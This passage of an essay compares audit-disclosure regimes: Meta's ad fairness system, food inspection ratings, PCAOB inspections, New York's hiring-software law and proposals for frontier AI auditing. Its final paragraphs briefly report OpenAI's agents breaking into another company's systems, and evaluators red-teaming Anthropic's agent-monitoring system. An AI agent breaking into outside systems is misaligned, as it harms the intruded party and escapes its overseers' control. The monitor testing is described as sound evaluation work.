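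The auditors could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that had the system on. Those advertisements therefore look close to the target partly because the estimate was based on them. But the raw shares also changed a lot. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the delivery of a hair product advertisement without the system and 43 to 44 percent with it, in an audience designed to be half Black and half white.

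With the system on, advertisements reached about 10 percent fewer people on the same budget, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it, so in those cases the company had narrowed the difference without giving either group more access. The settlement allows this because compliance is measured by views rather than by the number of people reached, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

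The system also worked less well where no court required it. Meta promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. When Imana and colleagues declared the same hair-product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55 to 60 percent of its views went to Black users. Variance stayed above 10 percent, much as it did with the system off.

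The legal obligation is a more likely explanation for this difference than publicity alone. Auditors had publicly criticised Facebook's job advertisements as well as its housing ones, but Meta had to meet targets only for housing. The test used only three audiences and one advertisement, which was not for a real job or loan, so the result may not hold for job and credit advertisements in general.

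Birhane and colleagues credit published investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with helping to inspire the government action that led to the settlement. HUD's case began before the 2019 delivery audit, but the audit made Facebook's denial harder to sustain.

Cost may explain part of the contrast with Gender Shades. A more accurate gender classifier was a better product, so the named companies had a commercial reason to improve theirs. Balancing who sees an advertisement constrains the software that Meta uses to earn money and raises prices for advertisers. Most audits of Facebook also covered no other company, so they lacked the rivalry that Raji and Buolamwini expected to add pressure. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, so retesting housing advertisements after that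 date could show whether the improvement depends on that oversight.

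## What disclosure did in other industries, and how much to publish

Food inspectors and accounting regulators were publishing their findings long before anyone audited AI systems, and researchers have studied some of the effects. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audit systems, mostly in the United States, in fields from nursing homes to organic farming, then looked for studies on each design choice. They describe their survey as "selective and incomplete", so we can't use it to estimate how often disclosure works.

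They sort the choices into five groups: how auditors pick a target and set the scope, how independent they are, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards they follow, and what happens after the audit, including disclosure. They suspect that these choices depend on one another, so that access, for example, may only help if the auditor is also independent.

### Publication without independence or access

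The scholars' main example of a company controlling its own audit is HireVue, which put its auditor's report behind a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue decided the scope, and the auditor reviewed documentation for only one of the firm's assessments of job candidates and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue then announced the results through its own public relations channels. Releasing the full report to everyone would have shown how narrow the audit was, but the data and models would still not have been independently tested.

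The evidence on auditor independence is stronger than the evidence on disclosure. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in India by Duflo and colleagues (2013), in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the factories they audited. The factories then cut their pollution. The auditors reported to the state regulator, so publicity may have played no part. Raji and colleagues also cite studies which found that car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones.

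The authors consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, while outsiders who study AI products have faced legal threats and paywalls. Black-box audits such as Gender Shades don't need privileged access, but they can't check a company's internal safeguards.

### Food inspections

According to Raji and colleagues, one study found that compulsory disclosure made food businesses comply better with safety rules. The study comes from Berlin, where the district of Pankow began publishing inspection results in 2009 and two other districts copied its system. Inspectors gave minus points for violations, and each business received one of five faces, from smiling to sad. The face appeared online and was also supposed to appear on the premises.

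Bavorová, Fietz and Hirschauer (2017) surveyed businesses in the three districts for *Does disclosure of food inspections affect business compliance?* The more a business expected a bad rating to hurt its sales, the more likely it was to comply with the rules. Fietz's 2020 dissertation on food businesses' compliance and transparency schemes, *Die Gesetzestreue von Lebensmittelunternehmern und der potenzielle Einfluss von Transparenzsystemen*, found that owners who would feel ashamed of a published violation also complied more. The hope of extra sales from a good rating seemed to matter less, and the perceived chance of getting caught had no clear effect.

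These results fit the theory that companies fear bad publicity, but they do not show that publication improved compliance. The researchers surveyed businesses once, in 2014, and had no earlier measurements or districts without disclosure for comparison. Owners who worry about their reputation may run cleaner kitchens whether or not anyone publishes inspection results. The sample was also small, at 186 usable questionnaires, and only 34 of the 477 rated businesses in the Lichtenberg district replied.

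The owners probably answered honestly. In two districts, the researchers varied the date on the cover letter according to the business's published score so that they could check the scores owners reported. Every answer matched. But Fietz describes the influence of disclosure only as "potential", a weaker claim than the summary in *Outsider Oversight* makes.

A randomised trial in the area around Seattle provides better evidence. King County introduced restaurant ratings in 2017, with placards at the entrance that ran from "needs to improve" to "excellent". Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, divided most of the county into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness and randomly chose the order in which they would get the ratings, one region per quarter. They could then compare regions that had placards with regions that were still waiting,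 using this model:

illness rate = region's usual level + county-wide level that quarter + effect of ratings

The ratings had no detectable benefit. Reported illness was 0.15 cases per 10,000 people higher with ratings than without, about 14 percent of the usual quarterly level, but chance could easily explain the difference. Hospital admissions barely changed. An earlier, non-randomised study in Los Angeles had reported a 20 percent drop in admissions after grading began. The King County trial had about an 85 percent chance of detecting a drop of that size in reported illness. It could have missed a smaller one, and its data were compatible with a drop of up to 7 percent.

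The researchers also sent in separate inspectors, who observed kitchens without giving grades or issuing reports and found no significant improvement in food handling. Over the same period, the county's own inspectors recorded fewer high-risk violations, the only kind that counted towards the rating, while low-risk violations held steady. The most likely explanation is that the county's inspectors became more lenient once a restaurant could lose its rating over a violation. Someone who judged the scheme by its published ratings would have concluded that restaurants had become safer.

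Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the King County study and *Outsider Oversight*, had found similar problems in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), an analysis of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions. According to Raji and colleagues' summary, it found that grades were inflated and inconsistent and that inspectors were diverted from more serious hazards. In San Diego, where a restaurant needed 90 points for an A, scores bunched at the threshold. Handan-Nader and colleagues think it implausible that restaurants were cleaning up exactly enough to earn an A, and suspect that inspectors were avoiding confrontations.

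The evidence from food safety is therefore mixed, and the best-designed study found no benefit. But that study did not test publicly naming poor performers, because King County put placards on all its restaurants and issued no press releases about the worst. Handan-Nader and colleagues contrast this with Johnson's (2020) study of workplace safety, in which press releases about firms with particularly bad inspections appeared to deter violations at other firms nearby. Those press releases are closer to what Gender Shades did, and Johnson's finding suggests that a few prominent criticisms may have more effect than rating every business.

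Voluntary disclosure attracted few businesses in Germany. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia let food businesses with good inspection results display a smiling face, and about 520 of its 93,000 registered businesses took part. The state ended the scheme in 2013, citing the low uptake. Berlin's compulsory version ended a year later, after two supermarket chains won in court.

### The threat to publish

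American accounting regulation is the clearest example of using the threat of publication to get firms to fix problems. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Part I of each inspection report describes faults in particular audits and is public from the start. Part II criticises the firm's quality control, the systems that should prevent such faults. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation* page, the Board keeps Part II private at first and publishes a criticism only if the firm fails to address it satisfactorily within 12 months.

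An accounting firm can't keep a botched audit out of Part I by fixing its procedures afterwards, although *Outsider Oversight* describes the rule as if it covered every deficiency inspectors find.

During the 12 months, the firm submits evidence of its changes, and the Board decides whether they are enough. A firm that disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision before the criticisms become public. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that publication reflects a judgment about the firm's effort and progress on those criticisms during that year.

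The process can be slow. In October 2011 the Board published unresolved criticisms of one of the four largest accounting firms for the first time. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reported that they came from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte. Clients and investors had waited about four years to learn that the Board saw "cause for concern" in the firm's quality controls.

The rule gives a firm a reason to fix problems that nobody outside can see, but there is little direct evidence that the threat of publication works. Raji and colleagues cite studies that found that firms the Board could inspect did better audits, and that weaker auditors left the market after inspections began. Those studies measured the effect of inspection as a whole, including the findings published immediately, so they can't isolate the effect of the 12-month rule.

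*Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2015) examined another public criticism of Deloitte, a December 2007 disciplinary order that was separate from the 12-month process. Over the next three years, Deloitte became less able to keep and attract clients than its largest rivals, and its fees grew more slowly. But the researchers found little or no evidence that its audits differed in quality from its rivals' before or after the order. The order cost Deloitte money without measurably improving its audits, although there may have been little difference to correct.

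A big improvement in published results can be hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimated a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explained the fall in the four largest firms' audit deficiencies between 2024 and 2025. The firms might have done better audits, or the PCAOB might have changed its inspection methods or become more lenient. King County could tell such explanations apart because it had sent in a second set of inspectors.

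If Gender Shades had followed a 12-month rule, the public might never have learned the companies' names, since all three released new versions within that time. The threat of publication alone might have produced those fixes. But neither customers nor competitors such as Kairos would have learned about the faults. Somebody would also have had to judge whether each fix was adequate, and a pair of academics has no legal authority to demand evidence from companies, as the PCAOB does from accounting firms.

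### A register of audits

Raji and colleagues propose broader disclosure for AI. Every audit would produce a report stored in a central database, with summaries open either to the public or to approved applicants. They argue that this would stop companies from using pre-publication review and non-disclosure agreements to edit or suppress results, while still protecting trade secrets. Regulators would learn about faults directly and could use this information in enforcement.

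They class both this proposal and the accounting rule as restricted transparency. But the PCAOB withholds a criticism completely if the firm fixes the problem, whereas the register would record every audit and limit the detail or the readership. The register would therefore give researchers the complete list of audits they need to count how often companies fix what auditors report.

The authors leave open the choice between public summaries and approved readers, which matters more than their brief discussion suggests. If only approved readers can see the results, customers can't compare products and journalists may not be able to report on them, so most of the pressure would have to come from regulators. The authors also don't settle whether a law should create the register or the industry should do it voluntarily. The smiling faces of North Rhine-Westphalia are a reason to doubt the voluntary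 version.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has already tried compulsory publication for one kind of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use the software. The summary gives an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. For software that selects or rejects candidates, the calculation is:

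impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the software. The law relies on publicity and other anti-discrimination laws to get employers to change.

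For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found posted audit reports from only 18 (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used the software it covers and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

Employers have a lot of room to make that decision. The city's rules cover software only if it replaces human judgment, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can conclude the score is just one factor among several, and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Someone who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, mistaken or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

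Companies' discretion may also skew which results are published. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have produced results that even, or employers with worse results may have decided they were exempt or stopped using the software. Published results are poor evidence about the whole market if companies can choose whether to publish them.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and criticised the responsible city department for relying on complaints. Candidates who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

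So far, the city's law has mostly failed to get employers to publish audits. Too few have published for anyone to learn whether publication makes hiring software fairer.

### The case for confidentiality

There are good reasons to keep parts of some audits private. Companies have trade secrets, and a report that explains how an AI developer protects its models from theft could help a thief. This security concern is much stronger for an audit of a company's defences than it was for Gender Shades. Confidentiality may also get auditors better access, since a company has a reason to show them less if it expects everything they find to be published.

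In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of companies that develop the most capable AI systems to interview staff and see a great deal of private information, including the insides of models, training processes and governance records. They argue that many of these details should stay confidential and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. Auditors and companies could therefore publish summaries or redacted reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

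Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would give the public more information. They propose that evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would have to publish a response saying which recommendations it planned to adopt.

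The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | Who sees more | Who controls what stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB inspections | Faults in particular audits; quality-control criticisms left unfixed after 12 months | The inspected firm and regulators | The PCAOB, subject to review |
| Register (Raji and colleagues) | Summaries of all audits, unless only approved readers can see them | Regulators and possibly approved readers | Not settled |
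| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios, if the employer decides that the law applies | The employer and its auditor | Largely the employer |
| Brundage and colleagues | Summaries or redacted reports | Boards, executives and sometimes regulators | Auditors and companies |
| Charnock and colleagues | Detailed reports at least quarterly | The developer; boards or governments for serious concerns | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions |

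The usefulness of a summary depends on the rules about what it must contain. If a company can negotiate the wording with an auditor it pays, it may gain the kind of control that HireVue had. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for standard report structures, disclosure of financial ties and new ways of paying auditors. Charnock and colleagues address it more directly by giving the evaluator the final say over unfavourable findings. But their evaluators would still work under terms agreed with the developer, so they would not strictly be third-party auditors.

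Both proposals rest mainly on argument and comparisons with other industries. Charnock and colleagues can also point to two trials of embedded assessment. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems, though they could not query the model involved.

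The trials suggest that evaluators with inside access can find faults that outsiders would probably miss. Neither trial compared confidential reporting with publication, so they don't show whether detailed public reports would lead developers to fix more problems or to let evaluators see less. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. If some developers publish detailed reports and others only summaries, researchers could compare how many recommendations each group carries out, as long as the evaluators keep a full record of their recommendations.
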